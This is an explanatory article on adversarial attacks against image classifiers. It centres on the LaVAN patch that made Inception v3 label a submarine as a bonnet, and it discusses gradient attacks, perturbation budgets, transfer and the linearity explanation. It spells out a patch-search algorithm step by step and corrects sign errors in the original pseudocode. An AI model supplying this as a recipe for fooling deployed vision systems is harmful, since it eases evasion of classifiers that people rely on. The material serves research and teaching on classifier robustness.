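# Adversarial perturbations in image classification: the submarine read as a bonnet, and the role of over-weighted inputs

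## What an image classifier computes and what counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier is a trained model that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "teapot", "tabby" or "volcano". The class with the highest score is the label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixel values that an attacker computes to make the label wrong while a person still sees the right object. The altered picture is an adversarial example. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) includes an example in which a square of visible noise, covering about 2% of a photograph, changed the label from "submarine" to "bonnet".

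People often explain such errors by saying that the network gives some inputs too much weight. That can mean several things, because a pixel has no weight of its own in a modern classifier, and its influence on the label varies from image to image. Following a photograph through the computation shows why.

### The classes

The classifier in the submarine case, Inception v3, learned its classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part that became the standard test, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked them against a definition of the class. When the organisers inspected 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five errors. Each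 photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several things.

The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by meaning, so each class stands for one meaning, though its name may be ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists "submarine, pigboat, sub, U-boat" as class 833 and "bonnet, poke bonnet" as class 452. WordNet, as reproduced in Litscape's *Definition of bonnet*, defines this bonnet as "a hat tied under the chin" and has a separate entry for the engine cover, together with "hood" and "cowling". The perturbed submarine image was therefore classified as a hat, not as the car part a British reader may think of.

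### From pixels to a label

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) outline the network in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. The network takes an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers in total. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and scaling converts it to a number from 0 to 1.

The first layer consists of 32 small filters. Each filter covers a window of 3 × 3 pixels, multiplies the 27 numbers in it by 27 weights and adds up the products. A non-linear step then changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The filter slides along by two pixels and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has filled a grid of 149 × 149 results. One filter may, for instance, produce large values wherever dark meets light. The next layer runs its own filters over these grids, and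 so on through more than forty layers. Networks built from such sliding filters are called convolutional networks. Without the non-linear steps, all the layers together would reduce to one weighted sum, and each pixel would have a fixed weight.

Every number inside the network is an internal feature, and the part of the image that can affect it is its receptive field. Based on the filter sizes in the outline, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 7 × 7 in the second and 47 × 47 in the seventh. Later layers apply filters seven cells long several times in succession to a grid of 17 × 17 cells, and by then a single feature can depend on the entire photograph.

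As the grids shrink, the number of features per cell grows, reaching 2,048 on an 8 × 8 grid. The network then averages each feature over the 64 cells. *Human Semantic Parsing for Person Re-identification* (2018), which reuses Inception v3 for another task, calls this step global average pooling. Averaging reduces the photograph to a list of 2,048 numbers and discards the position of each value, so a large value in a corner cell contributes as much as the same value in the centre.

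For each class the last layer holds 2,048 weights, one per averaged feature, and the weighted sum is the logit of that class, its raw score. The softmax step turns the thousand logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is the confidence in that class. The confidences always add up to one, even when the picture shows something that belongs to none of the thousand classes.

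The label depends only on which logit is highest, whereas the confidence depends on the gaps. The margin between two classes is the logit of one minus the logit of the other, and each extra unit of margin multiplies the ratio of their confidences by *e*, about 2.7. Take three invented logits, and suppose that a perturbation gradually lowers "submarine" and raises "bonnet" while "teapot" stays at zero:

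| Logits: submarine, bonnet, teapot | Margin of submarine over bonnet | Confidence in submarine | Confidence in bonnet | Confidence in teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 5, 4, 0 | 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 4, 5, 0 | −1 | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% |
| 3, 6, 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.2% |

Moving two logits by three units each has turned a confident right answer into an equally confident wrong one. A confidence of 95% reflects a gap between scores, which ordinary training tends to widen, and does not mean that the classifier is right 95 times in 100. In the Inception paper, Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that the usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger lead for the correct logit, however large the lead already is. They attributed overconfidence to this and trained their best version towards a target of roughly 90% for the correct class, with the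 rest spread evenly over the list of classes.

### The input gradient

Training sets the weights. For each training image, the program computes a loss, in the simplest case the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. It then uses backpropagation to work out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation starts at the logits, where the loss's rate of change for each class is the confidence it has minus the confidence it should have. In the first row of the table, with "submarine" as the correct class, that gives −0.05 for "submarine" and about +0.05 for "bonnet", so a higher "submarine" logit would lower the loss and a higher "bonnet" logit would raise it. The program then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer, to find the rate of change for every weight. Finally, it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that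 lowers the loss and goes on to more images.

An attacker can carry the same calculation one step further back, to the pixels. The weights now stay fixed and the pixels vary. The attacker also chooses which score to follow, for example the margin of "bonnet" over "submarine". The result is the input gradient, a list of 268,203 numbers that state how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. If $g_i$ is the entry for pixel value $i$, and the perturbation changes that value by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

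$$\text{change in score} \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If the gradient's entry for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The total change in the score is approximately the sum of these effects over all pixels, so sensitivity, the amount by which a score changes for a given change of the input, depends on the direction of the change. Random noise raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, and most of the effects cancel. A perturbation that matches the signs of the gradient makes every term in the sum positive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from this fact in the linear explanation they proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

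The input gradient is probably the closest thing to what people mean by the weight of a pixel. But it is specific to one image and one score, and it applies only to small changes in that image. When the pixels change enough, some sums inside the network cross zero, the non-linear steps let different features through, and the gradient changes.

### Budgets, aims and access

Image classifiers make many mistakes that are not adversarial. Inception v3, for example, ranked the wrong class first for 21.2% of the unaltered images in the ImageNet validation set. An adversarial example normally starts from an image that the classifier gets right, and a person must still see the same object after the image is changed. No formula captures that last condition, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead. This limit is called the budget and is often written ε.

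The most common budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. With a limit of 1/255, each value can rise or fall by at most one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore any change smaller than the precision of the file format. Another budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. A third limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, cites an attack that changes a single pixel. A fourth allows any change inside one region and none outside it. Karmon and colleagues used a mask that marks a square of 42 × 42 pixels. A perturbation that replaces the pixels of a small region is called a patch.

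These budgets disagree about what is small. The table compares three invented perturbations of a 299 × 299 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Perturbation | Largest change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one step of 255 | 0.004 | 2.03 | 89,401 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value in a 42 × 42 square moves by half the range | 0.5 | 36.4 | 1,764 |

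Turning one pixel from black to white is a smaller change, by Euclidean length, than an invisible shift of the whole picture. The square is visible and far exceeds any budget meant to keep changes invisible, but it counts as adversarial because the object beside it remains in plain view. A claim that a classifier withstands attack therefore means little unless the budget is known.

Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, called the target class. Higham gives the example of a golden retriever image that a small network labels "cabbage butterfly" after an imperceptible change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than the source class, which is the label the network gave the unaltered image. Untargeted attacks are easier because any of the 999 other classes will do.

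The attacker's access to the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to inputs and outputs, but can still estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly in turn and recording the effect on the scores. Done naively, this takes 268,203 trials for a single gradient on a 299 × 299 image. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a different network and rely on transfer, which means that a perturbation also works on a model, image or position it wasn't computed for.

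### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep networks. In the mid-2000s, researchers evaded spam filters by inserting words typical of legitimate mail. These filters were built on linear models, which add up scores for the words in a message. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) presented the first attack on deep image classifiers. That paper also introduced the term "adversarial example".

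The team took an image and a wrong label and looked for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that would produce the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting to find the smallest change that worked, and the method succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. Across 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between 0 and 1.

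The size of a perturbation alone cannot explain why a network misclassifies an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong, computed to mislead the network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same images also sometimes fooled separately trained networks. This surprised the team most, though they measured it only on the digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Altered digits that always fooled one network fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the team enlarged the perturbations by roughly half, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for random noise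 of the new size was 2.7%. Because the two networks shared no training images, some of what the perturbations exploit must come from the task or the way of training, not from an accident of one network's weights.

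## How the submarine was turned into a bonnet

The perturbations in the 2013 experiments covered the whole image and were too faint to see. In LaVAN ("Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise"), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, Karmon and colleagues instead kept the perturbation inside a small square beside the object and let it be as conspicuous as the attack required. They were looking for blind spots in a good classifier and did not try to make a patch that would work in front of a camera.

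The submarine is one of four photographs in the paper's opening figure. Inception v3 labelled the original "submarine" with 98.9% confidence and the altered version "bonnet" with 99.1%. These percentages put a lower limit on how far the logits moved. Before the attack, "bonnet" had at most 1.1%, so the logit for "submarine" was higher by at least ln(98.9/1.1), or 4.5. Afterwards, "submarine" had at most 0.9%, so the logit for "bonnet" was higher by at least 4.7. The patch therefore shifted the difference between the two logits by at least 9.2, while leaving 98% of the pixels unchanged.

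### The setting

The team had white-box access to the pretrained Inception v3 that comes with PyTorch, a widely used software library. The 42 × 42 patch had three colour values per pixel, so they had 5,292 numbers to choose. They placed the patches around the corners of the image, where the patches were least likely to cover the main object.

For each trial, Karmon and colleagues drew a photograph, a target class and a position at random, so the result does not depend on any likeness between a submarine and a bonnet. The other three pairs in the figure are just as arbitrary. The classifier labelled a quail as a spiny lobster (94.6% confidence), a conch as a go-kart (98.1%) and a lifeboat as a Scotch terrier (99.8%).

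### The algorithm

A mask $m$ marks the square. It holds a 1 for every pixel value inside the square and a 0 for every value outside. If $x$ is the photograph and $\delta$ is the list of patch values, the network receives the image

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Outside the square, the first term keeps the photograph and the second is zero. Inside the square it is the other way round, so the patch replaces that part of the photograph. In the standard method the attacker adds $\delta$ to the photograph, and the original pixels still contribute to the sum.

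The attacker then looks for the patch values that make the following difference as large as possible:

$$z_{\text{target}}(x') - z_{\text{source}}(x')$$

An attacker could raise the confidence in the target class, "bonnet", or lower the confidence in the source class, "submarine". Karmon and colleagues did both at once, but with logits instead of confidences, to increase the margin of "bonnet" over "submarine". They said this made the search faster. Unlike confidences, logits can change without affecting one another.

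The softmax formula suggests another reason. A confidence $p$ rises with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is almost zero when $p$ is almost zero. When the confidence in "bonnet" is 0.01%, a search that follows the confidence has a gradient roughly ten thousand times smaller than one that follows the logit.

The search itself is a short loop:

1. Fill the square with zeros, which makes it black, and run the network on the result.
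2. Use backpropagation to compute two input gradients, one for the logit of the target class and one for the logit of the class to be pushed down.
3. Subtract the second gradient from the first, and move every patch value a small step in the direction of the difference.
4. If the patch has to stay within the range of a real image, set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
5. Run the network again. Stop if the confidence in the target class has reached a chosen threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

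In the experiments the threshold was 90%, and the team gave up on a patch after 10,000 rounds.

If a patch value is 0.50, and raising it changes the "bonnet" logit at a rate of 0.02 and the "submarine" logit at a rate of −0.01, the difference between the two gradients is 0.03. With a step size of 1, the value becomes 0.53, and the margin of "bonnet" over "submarine" grows by about 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. The loop updates all 5,292 values this way at once, then recomputes the gradients, because the old ones are accurate only near the old image.

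### Errors in the printed pseudocode

Anyone who programs the attack from the paper should know that the printed pseudocode has the wrong sign in step 3. It subtracts the difference between the gradients from the patch, although the stated aim is to make the margin larger. The correct update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,(\nabla_{\text{target}} - \nabla_{\text{source}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With the printed minus sign, the value in the example would fall to 0.47 and the picture would become slightly more of a submarine. The first version of the paper also repeated a gradient term in the pseudocode. The revised version corrected the repetition but kept the sign.

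A second stray minus sign appears in the running text, where the formula for the altered image subtracts the patch instead of adding it. If both minus signs applied, they would cancel, because lowering $\delta$ would then raise the pixel values. But the pseudocode adds the patch, so its update goes the wrong way. Given the success rates, the program the team ran was almost certainly correct, and these errors are only in the write-up.

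The displayed objective and the pseudocode differ on which class to push down. It is the source class in the objective, but the class that currently scores highest in the pseudocode. At the start, both are "submarine". If the pseudocode were followed literally, the patch would stop changing as soon as "bonnet" scored highest, even with a confidence of only 40%, because both gradients would then be for "bonnet" and their difference would be zero.

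A programmer can avoid this by always subtracting the logit of the source class, or by subtracting the highest logit among the classes other than the target. The second option works better if the logit of a third class, say "teapot", rises above those of both the source and the target as the image changes.

### Network domain and image domain

The submarine attack left out step 4, which is optional. Karmon and colleagues distinguished between the image domain, where patch values stay between 0 and 1 like those of any scaled photograph, and the network domain, where they can be any number. A white pixel has the value 1 in each colour, but a network-domain patch might contain a 12 or a −7. A first-layer filter multiplies 12 by its weight just as it would multiply 0.5, and the product is twelve times what a white pixel could contribute. Karmon and colleagues compared such a patch to a very bright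 torch shone into someone's eye.

Ordinary image files can't store these values and screens can't show them, so the team rescaled the patches to the valid range for the figure. The printed picture of the submarine is therefore not the exact input that Inception v3 classified as a bonnet. If the patch values had run from −4 to 6, for example, rescaling would have squeezed them into a range one-tenth as wide, keeping the pattern but greatly reducing its contrast. The paper doesn't give the true range or the label that Inception v3 assigns to the rescaled picture, which may well be "submarine".

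The example shows that 2% of the input numbers, once changed, can outweigh the rest if there is no limit on their values. Evidence for an attack on actual images has to come from the results in the image domain.

### How often the attack worked

The single-image experiment used the network domain throughout. Karmon and colleagues reported that 79% of 110 configurations reached 90% confidence in the target class. The target class came first in 91%, whatever its confidence, and the source class no longer came first in 98%. So in about 7% of cases the patch removed the correct label without producing the intended one, and in about 12% it produced the intended label with less than 90% confidence.

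The paper is inconsistent about the number of trials. It introduces the experiment as 100 random combinations of image, target class and position, then gives percentages out of 110, and a few lines later reports 75 successes out of 100. The percentages do match whole numbers of cases out of 110, namely 87, 100 and 108. The "75 out of 100" may be left over from an earlier round of the experiment. The discrepancy matters little, since the standard error with about a hundred random trials is around four percentage points anyway.

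In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), who were not part of the original team, reran the attack on Inception v3 at a much larger scale to test a defence. They used all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, placed each patch at random along the border and drew a random target class. They describe the patch values as staying within the image domain. They allowed only 1,000 rounds per image, a tenth of the original limit.

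Without the defence, a 42 × 42 pixel patch cut the network's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%. A 52 × 52 patch, about 3% of the image, cut it to 2.79%, and a 60 × 60 patch, about 4% of the image, cut it to 0.78%.

With the smallest patch, the network misclassified roughly 85% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. That figure counts any wrong label, so it should be compared with the 98% above, not the 79%. Restricting the attack to real pixel values and running fewer rounds seems to weaken it somewhat, but it remains very effective. This result is better evidence than the submarine that a small patch beside an object can make Inception v3 misclassify it, at least when the attacker has the model and computes a new patch for every photograph.

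### A shift of one pixel

When the team moved a single-image patch by one pixel in any direction, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. Naseer and colleagues also described the attack as highly sensitive to position. A patch also failed on a different photograph unless the team copied a border of the original photograph along with it. The paper gives the width of that border as "about 25% pixels" on each side, which could mean 25 pixels or 25% of some unstated length.

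The border suggests that the patch worked only in combination with the pixels next to it. This fits the structure of the network. By the seventh layer, receptive fields are already larger than the patch, so many internal features depend on both the patch and the photograph. The search adjusted 5,292 numbers to a single set of surroundings, for up to 10,000 rounds, and never rewarded a patch for working anywhere else.

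The sliding filters may add to the problem. Many layers in a convolutional network move their filters two pixels at a time or keep only some of their results, which is known as downsampling. Shifting the picture by one pixel then changes which pixels fall together in a window, so the features the network detects can change instead of just moving with the picture. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, blamed downsampling for the large changes in output that small shifts can cause, and proposed a sampling method that removes them.

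*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) quantifies the effect for InceptionResnetV2, a related network. The network's deep layers keep one position in 60 along each side, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts should give an exact match.

Both papers deal with shifts of a whole picture, but Karmon and colleagues moved a patch across a fixed picture. They offered no explanation. Downsampling is a plausible partial explanation, but nobody in these studies tested it on the patches.

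### Patches for many images and positions

To make a patch that could be moved, the team changed the search to use a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position in every round. They inserted the current patch there and adjusted it one step away from the photograph's source class and towards a fixed target class. Relying on one background would not help a patch in most rounds. The search ended when the patch had produced the target class with at least 90% confidence in 30 rounds in a row.

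They made patches for 14 target classes in this way, one in each domain, and tried every patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. That gives 1,400 trials per domain. The table sets the results beside those of the single-image patches, which the team computed separately for each photograph:

| Patch | Target class at 90% confidence or more | Target class first | Source class no longer first |
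|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, network domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Many images, network domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Many images, image domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

In the network domain, the movable patches produced the target label almost as often as the tailor-made ones, though with less confidence. The limit on pixel values in the image domain made more difference. The classifier still gave the correct label in about a fifth of the image-domain trials, but in none of the network-domain trials. When an image-domain patch did change the correct label, the new label was nearly always the target.

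The last row is probably the most relevant to an attacker. Pasting a fixed square of ordinary pixel values into the corner of a photograph not used in the search produced the chosen wrong label about three times in four.

The team also tested whether position mattered by moving the network-domain patches across the test photographs in steps of two pixels. When they moved a "volcano" patch over a picture of a gondola, confidence in "gondola" fell to nearly zero wherever the patch was. Averaged over all target classes and photographs, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions, and the source class was no longer the top prediction at 97%.

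The 83% is higher than the 43% in the table, with the same patches and measure, because the table covers only the bottom right corner. A patch near the middle can hide part of the object, and it lies within the receptive fields of more features than a patch in a corner does. The higher figure therefore should not count as evidence for an attack that leaves the object uncovered.

Later work confirms that position matters. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), placing patches using a program that outlines the objects in a picture raised the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions.

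Many of the movable patches, especially in the image domain, looked more like a miniature of the target class than like noise, with fur, eyes or the general shape of the class. They probably had to contain such features because they could not depend on a particular background. Karmon and colleagues described their patches as specific to one model and contrasted them with the printable patch of Brown and colleagues (2017), which had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions.

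Success varied widely between classes. In the image domain, the "baseball" patch reached an average confidence of at least 0.9 on most kinds of photograph, while the "volcano" patch never exceeded 0.5. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggested that a class which depends on the overall layout of a scene is harder to imitate in a small square than one with a distinctive local texture.

Almost none of the patches worked on some photographs. On pictures of an academic gown, 12 of the 14 patches had an average confidence of zero and even "baseball" reached only 0.18, whereas the "muzzle" patch reached 0.99 on pictures of a banana. But the team spread 100 test photographs over about 40 source classes, so the results for one class may reflect two or three particular pictures more than the class as a whole.

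## How many small influences, or a few large ones, add up to a wrong label

The faint perturbations of 2013 changed every pixel a little, while the submarine patch changed 2% of the pixels, with no limit on how much each could change. Both attacks are easiest to understand in a linear classifier, which has one layer of weights and no non-linear steps. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are strongly non-linear, with small pockets of wrongly labelled inputs scattered densely among correctly labelled ones. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued the opposite, that deep networks are too linear to withstand many small changes that all push the same way.

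### The greatest shift within a budget

With two classes, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. Leaving out a constant, the sum is the margin of one class over the other, $w\cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the margin by

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

This is the gradient formula for small changes, except that here it is exact for changes of any size and the gradient is the same for every image.

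Suppose each value may move by at most ε. No term in the sum can then exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and an attacker reaches all these limits at once by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The greatest shift is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, this shift equals $\varepsilon m n$. It grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", in which a faint pattern that matches the weights can outweigh a much stronger signal in the same picture. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$.

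If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a greatest shift of

$$\rho\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The attacker reaches it by changing each value in proportion to its weight, so the inputs with the largest weights change most.

If only a region $R$ may change, the weights outside it drop out. Let $a_i$ be the distance that value $i$ can move in the favourable direction. The greatest shift is

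$$\sum_{i\in R} a_i\,|w_i|$$

In the image domain, a pixel value $x_i$ can rise by at most $1-x_i$ or fall by at most $x_i$, so a mid-grey pixel can change by only half the range in either direction. In the network domain, $a_i$ has no limit, so a single non-zero weight inside the region is enough to produce a shift of any size.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give a general rule for budgets on the whole image in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If the budget limits $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ to ε, the greatest shift is ε times $(\sum_i|w_i|^q)^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Setting $p=2$ gives the Euclidean case, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives the per-pixel case. With $p=1$, the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the greatest shift is ε times the largest absolute weight. For a deep network, the input gradient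 replaces $w$ and the rule is approximate.

### A worked example

In this example with invented weights, a linear classifier has 268,203 inputs, as many as Inception v3. Some of its weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, so the Euclidean length of the list of weights is 0.01 × √268,203, or about 5.18.

An attacker who can change every pixel value by 2/255 (ε = 0.0078) can shift the margin by 0.0078 × 268,203 × 0.01, about 21, if each change has the sign that favours the wrong label. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by 0.0078 × 5.18, about 0.04, so aligning the signs multiplies the effect by about 518. A 42 × 42 patch covers 5,292 inputs, and moving each by 0.5 in the favourable direction shifts the margin by 5,292 × 0.01 × 0.5, about 26.

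Now suppose the weight vector has the same Euclidean length, 5.18, but only the 5,292 inputs under the patch have nonzero weights. If those weights are equal in size, each has a magnitude of 5.18/√5,292, or about 0.071.

| Attack | Shift with even weights | Shift with concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 2/255, random signs (typical shift) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Every value moves by 2/255, aligned signs | 21 | 3 |
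| Best change of Euclidean length 4.06 | 21 | 21 |
| Patch, every value moves by 0.5, aligned signs | 26 | 188 |

4.06 is the Euclidean length of the whole-image change in the rows above it. Against the concentrated weights, an attacker limited to this length would change only the 5,292 inputs, each by about 14 steps out of 255.

Concentrating the weights makes the classifier about seven times as sensitive to the patch and about one-seventh as sensitive to the faint change. Large weights on particular inputs therefore help an attacker who controls those inputs. An attacker who can change the whole image does not need large weights, because the effects of many small ones can add up in the same direction. The patch also shifts the evenly weighted classifier's output by 26, so a successful patch does not prove that the region under it had unusually large weights. The patch may succeed only because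 it can change each value so much.

Experiments on real linear classifiers show a similar pattern. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained linear support vector machines with different penalties on the weights. In a spam filter with 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 features, the attacker aimed to change as few features as possible. Performance fell most gradually for the classifier whose penalty kept the largest weight small and so spread the weights evenly. Against Euclidean attacks on handwritten digits, the standard penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights did better. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), linear classifiers with most of their weights set to zero tended to resist attacks with a per-pixel limit better than dense classifiers did, but they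 resisted Euclidean attacks about equally well or slightly worse.

### Pixels, directions and internal features

The claim that a network gives some inputs too much weight can refer to pixels, to directions of change or to internal features.

A classifier over-weights a few pixels if it gives them much more influence than their evidence about the object warrants. Uneven weights are one sign of this, though they can be appropriate, since the object may occupy only part of the picture. Demontis and colleagues measured evenness by dividing the average weight size by the largest. In the worked example, this gives 1 for the even weights and about 0.02 for the concentrated ones.

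A classifier over-weights a direction if a pattern of changes across many pixels shifts the margin more than it should, even though no single pixel stands out. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this precise for the case where both the classifier and the true rule are linear. If the angle between their weights is large, an attacker can push an image across the classifier's boundary without crossing the true boundary, even if the image is further from the classifier's boundary than from the true one.

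Over-weighting of internal features can occur only in a network with several layers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patch raises one of the final features of Inception v3 by 128 in a single cell. The feature's average over the 64 cells then rises by 2, and if the last layer gives it a weight of 0.5 for "bonnet", the "bonnet" logit rises by 1. That weight may be reasonable for the feature's values in ordinary photographs, in which case the problem would be the extreme value in one cell.

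### The evidence from trained networks

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the linear argument to apply to deep networks too, because the usual non-linear step is linear except for a bend at zero. Designers favour such steps because they make networks easier to train.

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker should need only one gradient and one step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving every pixel value up or down by ε, according to the sign of its gradient entry, a procedure they called the fast gradient sign method. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an earlier network of the Inception family, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After every pixel value was changed by about 1 on the 0–255 scale, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same. It labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode"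 with 8.2% confidence.

Error rates on whole test sets are stronger evidence than the panda, a single image that the network classified without much confidence even before it was perturbed. Besides MNIST, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier and test set | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
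|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

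The last row shows a radial basis function (RBF) network for contrast. An RBF unit responds strongly only near one stored point, and its response fades with distance in every direction, so moving an image further in a favourable direction cannot keep raising its score. The RBF network still mislabelled more than half of the attacked digits. Its main advantage was its low confidence in those mistakes, only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. It also generalises poorly. The team tried deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted the perturbations had high error rates on their training images.

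Random noise produced a similar contrast. The maxout network assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98.35% of noise images, while the RBF network never did. A linear score can become extreme far from any training image, and a large score there doesn't indicate whether the image contains a digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also traced the ten logits for a picture of a 4 as ε varied. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea of tiny isolated pockets. It also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks, since the second network only needs a gradient that points roughly the same way, not a pocket in exactly the same place. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the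 figure was 54.3%.

### Whether more inputs make matters worse

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) found the argument about the number of inputs unconvincing. They pointed out that the greatest shift grows with the number of inputs, but so does the margin the attacker has to overcome. If both grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack.

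The worked example shows that the disagreement depends on how closely the image matches the classifier's weights. Suppose pixel values are measured from mid-grey and every pixel is fully black or fully white, so each value is −0.5 or 0.5. If the image is unrelated to the signs of the equal-sized weights, the margin is typically about 2.6, and the aligned shift of 21 easily reverses it. If every pixel agrees with the sign of its weight, the margin is about 1,341, and the same shift is negligible. The dimension argument therefore holds only if the classifier's weights match faint patterns better than they match the images.

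Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. In every image, the left half was noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. To change the label, an attacker had to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, which changes the true class too. Linearity and 10,000 inputs were therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. This is consistent with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues, which was only that a linear classifier with enough inputs can have them.

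Tanay and Griffin also enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The error rate on unaltered digits remained 2.7%, and the alteration per pixel needed to mislabel 99% of the test digits barely changed. These alterations were visible and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7, unlike the noise that caused the panda to be labeled a gibbon.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offered a correction under which the dimension argument partly holds. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight size as fixed, but networks normally start training with smaller weights when they have more inputs. The greatest shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide range of networks with random starting weights. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring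 pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Gradients and vulnerability rose with the square root of the number of inputs, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Training on attacked images weakened this growth and, at high strength, ended it.

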